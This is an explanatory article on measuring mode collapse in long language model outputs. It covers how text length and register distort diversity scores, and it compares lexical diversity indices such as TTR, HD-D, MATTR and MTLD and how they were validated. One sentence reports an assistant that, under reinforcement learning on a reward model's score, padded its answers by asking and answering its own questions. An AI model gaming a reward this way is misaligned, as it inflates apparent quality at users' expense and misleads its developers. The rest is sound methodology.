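# Measuring mode collapse in long model outputs: how to control for length and register

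## What is mode collapse in long outputs, and why do length and register distort its measurement?

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model's outputs concentrate on a few patterns even though many would be acceptable. For example, a language model might write nearly every love story with the same seaside town and the same parting. Always naming Paris as the capital of France is not mode collapse, because no other answer is correct.

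The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, image generators in which one neural network makes pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The "modes" are the peaks in the distribution of real images, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that a collapsed generator reaches only some of them. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives the example of a generator that makes many pictures of the same dog from different views. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus applied the term to language models in the essay *Mysteries of mode collapse*. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci, an early OpenAI model, gave answers that were spread fairly evenly, while those of text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, leaned heavily towards 97.

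If a model is asked for a random number and answers 97, that single answer looks random. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, points out that the loss of diversity shows only across a whole body of outputs, and that casual users don't notice it. Random numbers are easy to compare, because two answers either match or do not. Two stories of a thousand words almost never match word for word, so anyone who wants to call them "the same" has to decide in what respect.

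### What post-training does

Most research on mode collapse compares a model before and after post-training. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, typically in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples of good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones.

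*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of diversity over 15 tasks, using the published intermediate versions of the *Olmo 3* (2025) models from each training stage. Two lines of assistants ended with 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity of meaning. The line that learned to reason from the outputs of only two teacher models lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, while the line with more varied training data lost more of it later, in preference training.

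Some of that loss is not mode collapse in the sense used here, because some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems. Narrowing among correct answers also reduces the benefit of majority voting. Two Olmo versions both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but the one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 percentage points from a majority vote over 16 attempts, while the other gained 7.

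### Diversity within a text and across outputs

Consider two very short stories:

> An ageing clockmaker unearths a sealed letter beneath the staircase and forgives his estranged brother.
>
> A widowed botanist discovers an unsent note inside the herbarium and pardons her absent daughter.

In linguistics, a token is one running word, and a type is one distinct word, however often it occurs. Each story has 15 tokens and 15 types, so neither repeats a word. Within-text diversity, meaning how little a single text repeats itself, is therefore as high as it can be, yet both stories have the same plot. Across-output diversity is how much several outputs differ from each other, whether they answer one prompt or many, and mode collapse is a loss of this diversity. A model could write a thousand such stories, each with a rich vocabulary, and give them all the same plot.

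The example also shows that outputs can be alike at several levels. The stories share only the words "a", "an", "the" and "and", but their grammar is identical, with the same parts of speech in the same order. They are also close in meaning and have the same structure, a discovery followed by a reconciliation. Each level needs its own measure. The software package that accompanies *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) counts repeated word sequences and part-of-speech patterns, compares meanings using embeddings, and includes a tool for comparing discourse structure.

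(Model developers use "token" in a slightly different sense, for the pieces, often shorter than a word, in which a model reads and writes. Lengths of model outputs given in tokens are counts of these pieces.)

An embedding is a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, that represents a text, placed so that texts of similar meaning should lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

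cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a set of outputs, researchers average it over all pairs (120 pairs for 16 outputs) and subtract the mean from 1 to get a diversity score.

Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern as in the two little stories, but in a much larger sample. They drew 16 stories for each of 500 writing prompts. A score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while embedding-based diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who looked only at the word score would conclude that post-training had made the stories more varied.

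Cosine values are hard to interpret on their own. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, against 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. But randomly paired answers mostly concern different subjects. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Much of the raw similarity therefore came from answering the same question, although the original same-prompt pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

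### The effective number

Where outputs fall into recognisable kinds, such as plots, one can count the kinds. A plain count treats a plot that turns up once like a plot that turns up every day. The effective number corrects for this: it is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same diversity value as the observed, unequal ones. With p₁, p₂ and so on for the shares of the kinds, its most common form is the exponential of the Shannon entropy,

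effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally common plots give an effective number of 4. If one plot accounts for 85% of the stories and three others for 5% each, the entropy is about 0.59 and the effective number is about 1.8. There are still four plots, but the collection is less varied than one with two equally common plots.

Distributions with different shapes can produce the same number. A value near 2 can come from two equally common kinds or, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, from one dominant kind with a tail of rare ones. They also report the share of the most common kind, a simple precaution worth copying.

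### Length as a confounder

A confounder is a property other than the diversity of interest that changes a diversity score. Length is the best-documented confounder. When the two short stories are joined, their 30 tokens contain only 26 types because small grammatical words repeat. The ratio of types to tokens drops from 1 to 0.87, even though the writing hasn't changed.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* shows how length affects diversity scores in 500 news articles. One of its scores takes the share of distinct sequences among all one-word, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences separately, then adds the four shares, so the maximum is 4. The full articles, which average 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences, which together average 76 words, scored 3.04.

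This matters because post-training usually changes the length of a model's answers. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), human raters and reward models (models that score answers in place of human raters) favour longer answers even at equal quality, and DPO passes on this bias when the preferred answers in the training pairs are usually the longer ones. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes how a company built its own assistant, DPO raised the average answer length on a Russian-language test from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. Reinforcement learning on the reward model's score alone made the problem worse, and the model began to pad its answers by asking and answering its own questions.

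Post-training can also shorten answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares twelve preference-training methods applied to one starting model, whose answers averaged 1,254 tokens. After training, the averages ranged from 516 to 1,588 tokens, and ten of the twelve methods, including DPO, made answers shorter. Developers' choices also affect length. The Olmo 3 team, for example, considered output length when choosing which version of its assistant to release. The direction of the measurement error is therefore unpredictable. On a simple word-diversity score, an assistant that writes more than its base model will look collapsed even if it is not, while one that writes less can look diverse despite a real collapse.

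How much length distorts the measurement depends on the score and the data. Karouzos and colleagues found that output length did not explain how their models ranked for diversity. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of French users' choices between pairs of chatbot answers, a word-variety score computed over a moving window of 50 words was almost unrelated to answer length (a rank correlation of 0.05). However, linguists designed that score to resist the effect of length.

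### Register as a confounder

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation and purpose, such as news reports, conversation or step-by-step instructions. Suppose one model answers requests for advice in numbered lists and another answers in narrative. The lists will repeat headings and imperative verbs, while the narratives will repeat pronouns and past-tense verbs. A score that counts repeated words or grammatical patterns will rank the models by these differences in register, regardless of how varied their advice is.

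Base models and assistants can respond to the same prompt with very different kinds of text. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, gave both kinds of model a problem about an overworked student named Clara and asked for a creative solution. One base model produced a single unfinished line about enticing donors, another added a question to the exercise, and a third supplied marking instructions. All three had continued the text as if it were a page from a workbook. When given unfinished sentences, the assistants sometimes commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted instead of continuing the text. A diversity score computed on such outputs compares worksheet fragments with chat replies.

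A partial remedy is to fix the opening. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had every story begin with "Once upon a time", and supplied those words to the base models so that they had a fairy tale to continue. The instruction-tuned models still produced a substantially narrower range of stories than the base models did, which makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to base models misinterpreting the task.

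Even the format of an answer can change a diversity score substantially. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but the effective number of comparisons was 6.23 because 132 answers, most of them from five models, listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86 and the river's share was 85.1%. Whether a list counts as diversity is debatable, since it does show the user more ideas, but a model that always gave the same list would score well on this measure despite being fully collapsed.

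### Length of outputs and number of outputs

The length of each output is easy to confuse with the number of outputs. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt, and Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 from each model. Cheng and colleagues sampled 100 rollouts of up to 4,000 tokens each, where a rollout is one complete output, from the prompt to the stop.

Sampling more outputs reveals more kinds of output, much as a longer text contains more distinct words. A plot with a 5% share has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 stories and a 92% chance in 50, so the number of plots found will rise with the number of stories even if the model has not changed. Extra outputs make the mean pairwise cosine steadier without pushing it up or down, but the length of each text may still shift it. Cheng and colleagues found that embedding-based diversity generally fell, nonlinearly, as outputs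 grew longer.

Scores computed on pooled text mix the number of outputs with the length of each output. Sixteen stories of 1,000 words and 160 stories of 100 words both total 16,000 words, but the second pool can contain ten times as many plots. Cutting every story to the same length does not correct for comparing 16 stories with 50, and drawing 50 stories from each model does not correct for one model's stories being twice as long.

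## Why does word variety seem to fall as a text grows, and which indices correct for it?

The simplest measure of word variety is the type-token ratio (TTR). With V for the number of types (distinct words) in a text and N for the number of tokens (running words),

TTR = V / N

The ratio falls as a text grows because common words come back almost at once, while new words arrive ever more slowly. The start of this is visible even in a ten-word sentence, "The dog chased the cat, the cat climbed the tree":

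| Word | The | dog | chased | the | cat | the | cat | climbed | the | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| TTR so far | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Once a word has been repeated, each new word slightly raises the ratio of distinct words to total words, and each further repeat lowers it. As the text grows, repeats increasingly outnumber new words.

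How soon a word comes back depends on its frequency. Baayen (1996), in *The Effects of Lexical Specialization on the Growth Curve of the Vocabulary*, puts the share of "the" in English at about 6%. If one treats each token as an independent random draw, a word with share p has turned up at least once among the first N tokens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

The probability that "the" has appeared at least once reaches 95% after only 50 tokens. After that, "the" keeps adding to the token count N but almost never to the type count V. A word that makes up one in 10,000 tokens has a 0.5% chance of appearing in the first 50 tokens and a 63% chance of appearing in the first 10,000, so new rare words keep appearing as the text grows. Baayen notes that roughly half of the types in a text occur only once. These are called hapax legomena, or hapaxes.

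Researchers have looked for a correction for more than a century. Their indices fall into three families: formulas that transform the number of types (V) and tokens (N), indices based on random samples of the text, and indices based on running segments of it. All of them measure diversity within a text, not across outputs, and all depend on what counts as a type. Many studies count "house" and "houses" as two types and others count them as one, but the length problem occurs either way.

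### Formulas that transform the two counts

The first family keeps V and N but replaces plain division with a formula meant to follow the growth of the vocabulary. Bestgen (2024), in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, names three as the most frequent in research on language learners:

Guiraud's R = V / √N

Herdan's C = log V / log N

Maas's a = (log N − log V) / (log N)²

Each formula assumes that vocabulary grows with text length in a particular way. R stays constant if vocabulary grows with the square root of length, so that a text four times as long has twice as many types. C stays constant if vocabulary is a fixed power of length, V = N^C. With C = 0.9, a text of 100 words has about 63 types and one of 10,000 words has about 3,981. On a plot of log V against log N, this relationship is a straight line through the origin.

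Maas's formula can be rearranged as log V = log N − a(log N)². This curve also starts at the origin, but it bends downwards, more so when a is larger. A high a therefore means low diversity, the opposite of R and C. The value of a, unlike that of C, also depends on the base of the logarithm.

Zechner (2023), in *Length Dependence of Vocabulary Richness*, tested these formulas on Swedish newspapers, novels, blogs, parliamentary records and other collections of up to 500 million tokens. He cut each collection into pieces of equal length, averaged the number of types per piece, and repeated this for lengths from 10 tokens upwards. C fell steadily as the pieces grew, and R rose. Maas's index separated the collections slightly better than C did. V divided by N^0.75, a compromise between the TTR and Guiraud's R, gave much flatter curves.

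Suppose a writer's vocabulary grew exactly as N^0.75. A 2,000-word text by this writer would have a TTR 29% lower than a 500-word text, and an R 41% higher. If an assistant wrote answers four times as long as its base model's, in otherwise identical prose, diversity would appear to fall when measured by TTR and rise when measured by R.

Choosing a better exponent does not solve the problem, because different kinds of text have different curves. Zechner tried adding correction terms to Herdan's C and found that the best coefficients varied considerably between collections. Some curves crossed. In 100-word pieces, all the novel collections ranked below most of the social media, but in 10,000-word pieces, two of the four novel collections ranked above every blog and forum. When two curves cross, a formula that always gives one kind of text the higher score must be wrong at some length. Zechner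 guesses that variety in short pieces reflects sentence structure, with few grammatical words, while variety in longer pieces owes more to names and topics.

In 1998 the linguists Fiona Tweedie and Harald Baayen tested measures that were supposed to stay constant as a text grows, using English novels such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. In practice, every measure varied with text length. *Computational Constancy Measures of Texts* (Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara, 2015) reports that only two of them, Yule's K and Orlov's Z, converged towards a fixed value as the text grew. Z comes from a model of the whole word-frequency distribution, and Tanaka-Ishii's group later found that it rises rapidly in texts larger than 10 megabytes. Yule's K belongs to the next family of measures.

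### Random samples

One can also reduce every text to the same number of tokens and count the types, instead of predicting how vocabulary grows. The indices in the second family do this by drawing tokens from the text at random, ignoring their order.

The smallest sample in which a word can repeat has two tokens. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, proposed the probability that two individuals drawn at random from a population belong to the same group. For words, with fᵢ for the number of times type i occurs,

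Simpson's D = Σ fᵢ(fᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

In the sentence about the cat, "the" occurs four times and contributes 4 × 3 = 12, "cat" occurs twice and contributes 2 × 1 = 2, and the four words that occur once contribute nothing. D is therefore 14/90, or about 0.16. A higher D means more repetition. Many researchers subtract D from 1 to get the Gini-Simpson index, here 0.84, which is the probability that two tokens drawn at random are different words.

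The statistician Udny Yule had published a nearly identical measure in 1944, hoping to identify authors by it:

Yule's K = 10,000 × (Σ fᵢ² − N) / N²

For the example, Σ fᵢ² is 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 24, so K = 10,000 × 14/100 = 1,400. Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara point out that a larger K means a less rich vocabulary. The formula gives the chance of drawing the same type twice, although Bestgen links K to the chance of drawing two different types. Simpson noted that K differs from his own measure only in its scale factor and in using N instead of N − 1 in the denominator. He gave K's scale factor as 1,000 instead of 10,000, so comparing published values requires checking which factor was used.

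K is stable because rare words hardly affect it. A word that makes up 6% of a text adds 0.0036 to the sum of squared shares, whatever the length of the text, while a hapax adds nothing to Σ fᵢ(fᵢ − 1). New rare words can keep arriving without moving K much. Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara showed that K is essentially equivalent to the second-order Rényi entropy,

H₂ = −log Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of type i. Rényi entropies generalise Shannon entropy, and the higher orders give less weight to rare items. H₂ also leads to a second version of the effective number, 1/Σ pᵢ². For the example this is 1/0.24, or about 4.2 equally common words, although the sentence has six types. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, relates entropies of this kind to repeated sequences in order to compare human writing with model outputs of matched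 length.

K's insensitivity to rare words is also a weakness. K mostly reflects how often a text repeats its most common words, which in English are grammatical words such as "the" and "of". If a model began using a much smaller range of unusual nouns, K might barely change. Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara found that K cannot identify authors, which is what Yule designed it to do.

Larger samples give rare words more influence. Malvern and Richards (2002), in *Investigating accommodation in language proficiency interviews*, describe a program called vocd that uses samples of 35 to 50 tokens. It draws 100 random samples of 35 tokens from a text, without putting any token back within a sample, and averages their TTRs. It repeats this for 36 tokens, 37 and so on up to 50, which gives 16 points on the text's falling TTR curve. Finally it finds the value of D for which the following equation comes closest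 to those points, with N now standing for the sample size:

TTR = (D/N) × (√(1 + 2N/D) − 1)

This D, usually written vocd-D to distinguish it from Simpson's, rises with diversity. Malvern and Richards report values from 5, for a five-year-old child with a language impairment, to 120, for a sample of academic writing. For samples of 50 tokens, the equation gives corresponding TTRs of 0.36 and 0.85. Texts shorter than 50 tokens get no score, which excluded 7 of the 34 students in their study of oral French examinations.

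In their 2007 evaluation of the program *vocd*, Philip McCarthy and Scott Jarvis showed that text length still affects D, and that D largely reflects the sum of each word's probability of occurring in a sample of the text. These probabilities can be calculated exactly, so the random draws and the fitted curve are unnecessary. McCarthy and Jarvis called the index calculated this way HD-D, after the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement.

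### How to calculate HD-D

HD-D is the TTR one would expect in a random sample of n tokens from the text. Write choose(a, b) for the number of ways to pick b items out of a. There are choose(N, n) possible samples. A sample misses type i if all n tokens come from the N − fᵢ tokens that belong to other types, which can happen in choose(N − fᵢ, n) ways. The probability that type i appears at least once is therefore

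1 − choose(N − fᵢ, n) / choose(N, n)

Adding this probability over all types gives the expected number of types in the sample, and dividing by n turns it into a ratio:

HD-D = (1/n) × Σ [1 − choose(N − fᵢ, n) / choose(N, n)]

The example sentence has N = 10 and type frequencies of 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. With n = 5, there are choose(10, 5) = 252 possible samples.

- "The" is missing from choose(6, 5) = 6 of them, so it appears with probability 0.976.
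- "Cat" is missing from choose(8, 5) = 56, so it appears with probability 0.778.
- Each of the other four words is missing from choose(9, 5) = 126, so it appears with probability 0.5.

The expected number of types is 0.976 + 0.778 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.754, and HD-D is 3.754/5, or about 0.75. The TTR of the whole sentence is 0.60. HD-D is higher because samples of five tokens contain less repetition than the full ten.

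Bestgen (2025) reports in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* that Charles Muller had used almost the same method in 1964. Muller used the binomial distribution, in which each token has an independent chance of n/N of entering the sample. A type that occurs fᵢ times then appears with probability 1 − (1 − n/N)^fᵢ, which gives 0.74 for the example. This is close to the exact 0.75 even for ten words, and the two values get closer in longer texts.

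Simpson's measure is a special case of HD-D. In a sample of two tokens, the first is always a new type, and the second is a new type only if it is a different word. The expected number of types is therefore 1 plus the Gini-Simpson index, or 1.84 in the example, and HD-D at n = 2 is half of that, 0.92. Bestgen equates HD-D at n = 2 with the Gini-Simpson index. The two always rank texts in the same order, but their values differ (0.92 against 0.84) because HD-D is a TTR and the Gini-Simpson index is a probability.

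McCarthy and Jarvis proposed n = 42, which is in the middle of vocd's range. A different sample size can reverse a comparison. Suppose two texts have ten tokens each. The first uses one word five times and five other words once each, while the second uses five words twice each. In samples of two to seven tokens, the second text has more types on average because its words are evenly spread. From eight tokens upwards, the first has more because it contains six types and the second only five. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert warned of such reversals in species counts in 1971.

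### Running segments

Random sampling destroys the order of the words. Indices in the third family use stretches of text as they stand.

The mean segmental type-token ratio (MSTTR), which seems to go back to the psychologist Wendell Johnson in 1944, cuts a text into consecutive segments of n tokens and averages their TTRs. Malvern and Richards, who used it before turning to vocd, list its problems. Their teachers spoke enough for 100-word segments, but many students said fewer than 100 words in a five-minute conversation, so the students' segments had to be 30 words long and their ratios were not comparable with the teachers'. Most texts also have words left over after the last full segment, which MSTTR discards, and a word used once in each of two segments is never counted as repeated.

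The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which Michael Covington and Joe McFall introduced, avoids the remainder. It takes the TTR of tokens 1 to n, then of tokens 2 to n + 1, and so on to the end of the text, and averages all the values. With Vⱼ for the number of types in the j-th window,

MATTR = Σ Vⱼ / (n × (N − n + 1))

With windows of five tokens, the example sentence has six windows, which contain 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4 types, so MATTR is 21/30 = 0.70. MSTTR with the same segment length is 0.80, because its only boundary separates the two consecutive occurrences of "the cat", while three of the moving windows contain "cat" twice. HD-D at n = 5 is 0.75. The three values differ by up to 0.10, even though all are ratios for five tokens from the same sentence.

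Researchers on language learning usually set the MATTR window to 50 words, as the study of French chatbot votes did. The *MATTR* function in koRpus, an R package for text analysis, defaults to 100. In the *MATTR User Manual*, Covington (2007) recommends windows of 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition, and larger ones, up to the length of the shortest text, for estimating a writer's vocabulary size. Since the ratio falls as the window grows, a MATTR value is hard to interpret without its window size.

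MATTR also gives less weight to words near the beginning and end of a text. With a window of n words, the first word falls in one window, the second in two, and so on up to the n-th word, which falls in n. Bestgen shows the effect with artificial five-token texts in which one word occurs four times and another once. With a window of three, MATTR is 0.44 if the single word stands at either end and 0.67 if it stands in the middle, although the vocabulary is the same. This matters in practice only if hapaxes (words that occur once in a text) are unevenly spread. Among 180 texts by learners of Italian, Bestgen found some with many more hapaxes at the ends than in the middle and others with the opposite pattern.

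In a 200-word answer with a 50-word window, this reduced weight applies to the first and last 49 words, almost half of the answer. If a model opens and closes its answers with stock phrases, MATTR gives those phrases the least weight.

### MTLD

The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD), another index by McCarthy and Jarvis, turns the procedure round. MSTTR and MATTR fix the number of words and calculate the ratio, whereas MTLD fixes the ratio and counts how many words a text can sustain it for. The usual threshold is a TTR of 0.72, and McCarthy and Jarvis considered values from 0.66 to 0.75 usable. As Bestgen describes the procedure, it runs as follows:

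1. Take the first ten tokens and calculate their TTR.
2. Add one token at a time until the TTR drops below 0.72. This completes a segment.
3. Start again from the next token, with no memory of earlier words, and continue to the end of the text.
4. Use the unfinished segment at the end to estimate how long it would have become.
5. Repeat the whole procedure from the last word backwards.
6. Average the segment lengths from both passes.

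The result is a number of words, and a higher number means more diversity. The example sentence has a TTR of 0.60 after its first ten tokens, which is already below the threshold. Its MTLD is therefore 10, the lowest possible value when segments start with ten tokens.

Few texts end exactly where a segment does. Suppose 30 words are left over, with a TTR of 0.86. The ratio has fallen halfway from 1 to 0.72, so the usual calculation counts the remainder as half a segment, as if the full segment would have run to 60 words. This assumes that the TTR falls in a straight line, which it does not. A remainder in which no word repeats gives no estimate, because its TTR has not begun to fall. The remainder hardly matters in a text of several thousand words, but it may be a large part of a 150-word text.

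The backward pass helps because counting from the end of the text puts the segment boundaries in different places and leaves a different remainder. In 2020, Vidal and Jarvis proposed MTLD-W, a variant that reduces the instability caused by the last segment. Bestgen notes that MTLD-W scores correlate highly with those of the original MTLD.

### Global and local indices

HD-D, Simpson's D and Yule's K are global indices. They use the word counts of the whole text, so word order does not affect them. MSTTR, MATTR and MTLD are local indices, which count a repetition only if both occurrences fall within the same segment or window. In Bestgen's example, an essay's conclusion repeats much of its introduction, which lowers HD-D but not the local indices.

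Writing a sentence of ten different words twice shows how MATTR and HD-D can differ. With a five-token window, MATTR stays at its maximum of 1 because no window contains a repeated word. HD-D at n = 5 falls from 1 to 0.89 because a random sample can include the same word from both copies. Similarly, if a chatbot answer restated its opening passage 800 words later, the repetition would not lower its 50-word MATTR.

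Order matters in ordinary prose too, because words connected with a topic tend to appear close together. Baayen divided *Moby-Dick* into 40 equal slices and found that the name Ahab, which occurs 510 times in the novel, is absent from 11 of them, including the first five. A formula based on random draws therefore overestimated the number of types in the early parts of three novels, by up to 5% of the total vocabulary. When Baayen shuffled the sentences but kept each one intact, the discrepancy became insignificant, so it came from the order of topics and not from grammar.

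HD-D can therefore differ from MATTR even when both use the same number of tokens. The gap may be small in short texts. Bestgen cut 188 essays by Asian learners of English to 240 words each, and their mean MATTR was 0.775 in the original order and 0.780 with the words shuffled. The gap may be larger in novels and long model outputs, which have more room for changes of topic.

The same clustering limits what equal-sized samples can correct. HD-D removes the arithmetical effect of length, but it cannot make a fragment representative of the whole text. The first eighth of *Moby-Dick* does not mention Ahab, so no sample drawn from it can contain his name. If one model stops after the opening scene of a story and another writes five more scenes, their HD-D values may differ because the second model had more to write about.

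The choice of index depends on whether distant repetitions should count. Bestgen considers it reasonable to ignore them in texts as long as novels, but recommends HD-D for measuring a text's overall diversity unless the researcher specifically wants a local view. In long model outputs, a local view can help find where the model began to repeat itself. MATTR produces a separate ratio for every window, and these can be plotted in order, whereas HD-D gives a single value for the whole output.

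## How were these indices tested, and have semantic measures been tested as well?

McCarthy and Jarvis, who proposed both MTLD and HD-D, tested them in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010). They compared MTLD with vocd-D, HD-D, TTR, Maas's index and Yule's K on two collections of texts, and looked at four kinds of validity:

- Convergent validity means that an index agrees with others that are supposed to measure the same thing.
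- Divergent validity means that it does not simply follow measures of something else.
- Internal validity means that its values do not come from a flaw in its own construction, such as a dependence on text length.
- Incremental validity means that it adds information the other indices lack.

MTLD did well on all four, and it was the only index whose values did not vary with text length. McCarthy and Jarvis still advised researchers to use MTLD together with Maas's index and either vocd-D or HD-D, because each seemed to capture something the others missed.

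Bestgen's 2024 review in *Language Learning* ranks HD-D first and rejects Maas's index. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers test for an effect of length.

### Why cutting up a text is an unfair test

To test whether length affects an index, researchers need texts that differ in length but not in vocabulary. They usually get them by cutting one text into pieces, a method called parallel sampling. For example, they might shorten every text to 300 words, then divide each one into two pieces of 150 words, again into three of 100, and again into four of 75. The pieces of each size together contain the same words as the whole. If the whole text's score on an index equals the average score of its pieces, the researchers conclude that length does not affect the index.

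Bestgen objects that the pieces contain the same words but not the same repetitions. When a word occurs once in each half of a text, splitting the text removes that repetition. In the earlier example of a ten-word sentence written twice, parallel sampling would attribute the drop in HD-D to length, although the drop correctly reflects that the second half repeats the first. Local indices such as MATTR are less affected because they don't count distant repetitions, so the test favours them.

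McCarthy and Jarvis's 2007 evaluation of vocd made three arguments against HD-D, one of them based on parallel sampling. They calculated HD-D for the first 50 words of 141 texts, then for the first 51, and so on up to 200. On average, it dipped slightly and then rose. Bestgen repeated this with 188 essays and found the same average curve, but HD-D rose in some essays and fell in others. If HD-D simply grew with length, it would not have fallen in any of them. Each step adds new writing, which may be more or less varied than what came before.

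Their other argument was mathematical. If a word occurs once in a 100-word text, adding a second occurrence can raise HD-D, even though the text becomes more repetitive. HD-D depends on small samples, and the extra occurrence raises the word's chance of entering a 42-word sample from 42% to 66%. That increase can outweigh the slightly lower chances of all the other words. This is an odd property for a diversity index, but as Bestgen points out, it is unrelated to sensitivity to length.

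### The alternating-token method

Bestgen shortens a text by sampling words from all of it instead of cutting it into pieces. To get samples a quarter as long as the text, he divides it into consecutive groups of four words and randomly assigns one word from each group to each of four samples. The words in each sample stay in their original order. He repeats the draw 10,000 times and averages the scores.

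"The dog chased the cat, the cat climbed the tree" splits into five pairs of words. Taking one word from each pair produces samples such as "the, the, cat, climbed, tree" and "dog, chased, the, cat, the". TTR averages 0.74 over all 32 possible samples, compared with 0.60 for the full sentence. HD-D, computed with a sample size of five words, hardly changes, from 0.75 for the full sentence to an average of 0.74 for the samples.

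Bestgen also shuffled each text and took the first words of the shuffled version, and in another variant he put those words back in their original order. HD-D cannot fail the shuffled test, because a random sample of 50 words from a random half of an essay is also a random sample of 50 words from the whole essay, so the average stays the same. The alternating method is close to random sampling, so much the same reasoning applies. These tests confirm that HD-D removes the arithmetical effect of length, but they cannot show whether a text planned to be short would get the same score as a longer one by the same author.

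### Why a non-significant ANOVA proves nothing

Most studies test for length effects with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which checks whether the average scores at different lengths differ by more than chance would explain. If the difference is not significant, they treat the index as free of length effects. But a non-significant result only means that the data do not establish a difference.

Averages can also hide large changes. If one essay's score falls from 0.80 in short samples to 0.70 in long ones, while another's rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the average stays at 0.75 even though their ranking has reversed.

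Bestgen found both problems when he applied MATTR to the 188 essays:

| Test | 60 words | 80 words | 120 words | 240 words | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text cut into pieces | 0.7740 | 0.7744 | 0.7750 | 0.7753 | 0.67 |
| Text shuffled | 0.7803 | 0.7803 | 0.7802 | 0.7802 | 0.03 |

By the usual rule, MATTR passes the first test, in which Bestgen cut the essays into pieces, and fails the second, in which he shuffled their words. The scores of individual essays suggest the opposite. They hardly changed when the words were shuffled, and they were so consistent that a difference of 0.0001 was statistically significant. Cutting up the essays changed many scores considerably and altered how the essays ranked.

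He recommends the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts:

ICC = text variance / (text variance + length variance + residual variance)

Length variance covers shifts that affect all texts alike, such as a fall in TTR for every essay. Residual variance includes cases where length raises one text's score and lowers another's. An ICC of 1 means that each text gets the same score at every length. Bestgen cites a common rule that the ICC should be at least 0.90, and ideally 0.95, when important decisions depend on individual scores.

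### What Bestgen found

Bestgen used 188 argumentative essays by Asian learners of English, averaging 272 words, and 223 by French, German and Spanish learners, averaging 681. He shortened the first set to 240 words each and the second to 400, then compared ten indices under four tests: cutting up, shuffling, shuffling with the order restored, and alternating tokens.

TTR, Guiraud's R, Herdan's C and Maas's a all did very badly. So did an index that averages the TTR of random 50-word samples whose words are drawn with replacement. A sample from a short text is more likely to include the same occurrence of a word twice, which lowers the score.

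HD-D had an ICC of at least 0.9993 in six of the eight comparisons (four tests on two sets of essays). It did worse when Bestgen cut the essays into pieces, as he had predicted. MATTR, MTLD and the other indices based on running segments almost always had ICCs above 0.90. MATTR did slightly better than MTLD, though Bestgen considers the difference too small to say which is better. A third collection, in which learners retold a clip from Chaplin's *The Kid*, led to the same conclusions for speech.

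Studies disagree about HD-D. In *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices* (2024), Kyle, Sung and colleagues also studied learners' speech and found that neither Guiraud's R nor D (their label for both vocd-D and HD-D) was reliable across text lengths. They found support for optimised versions of MATTR and MTLD. Both sides reject Guiraud's R and accept MATTR as usable.

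None of Bestgen's length comparisons goes beyond 400 words, while many model outputs run to several thousand. His results are a good reason to avoid TTR for such outputs, but they do not show how stable the better indices are at that length.

### The second length problem

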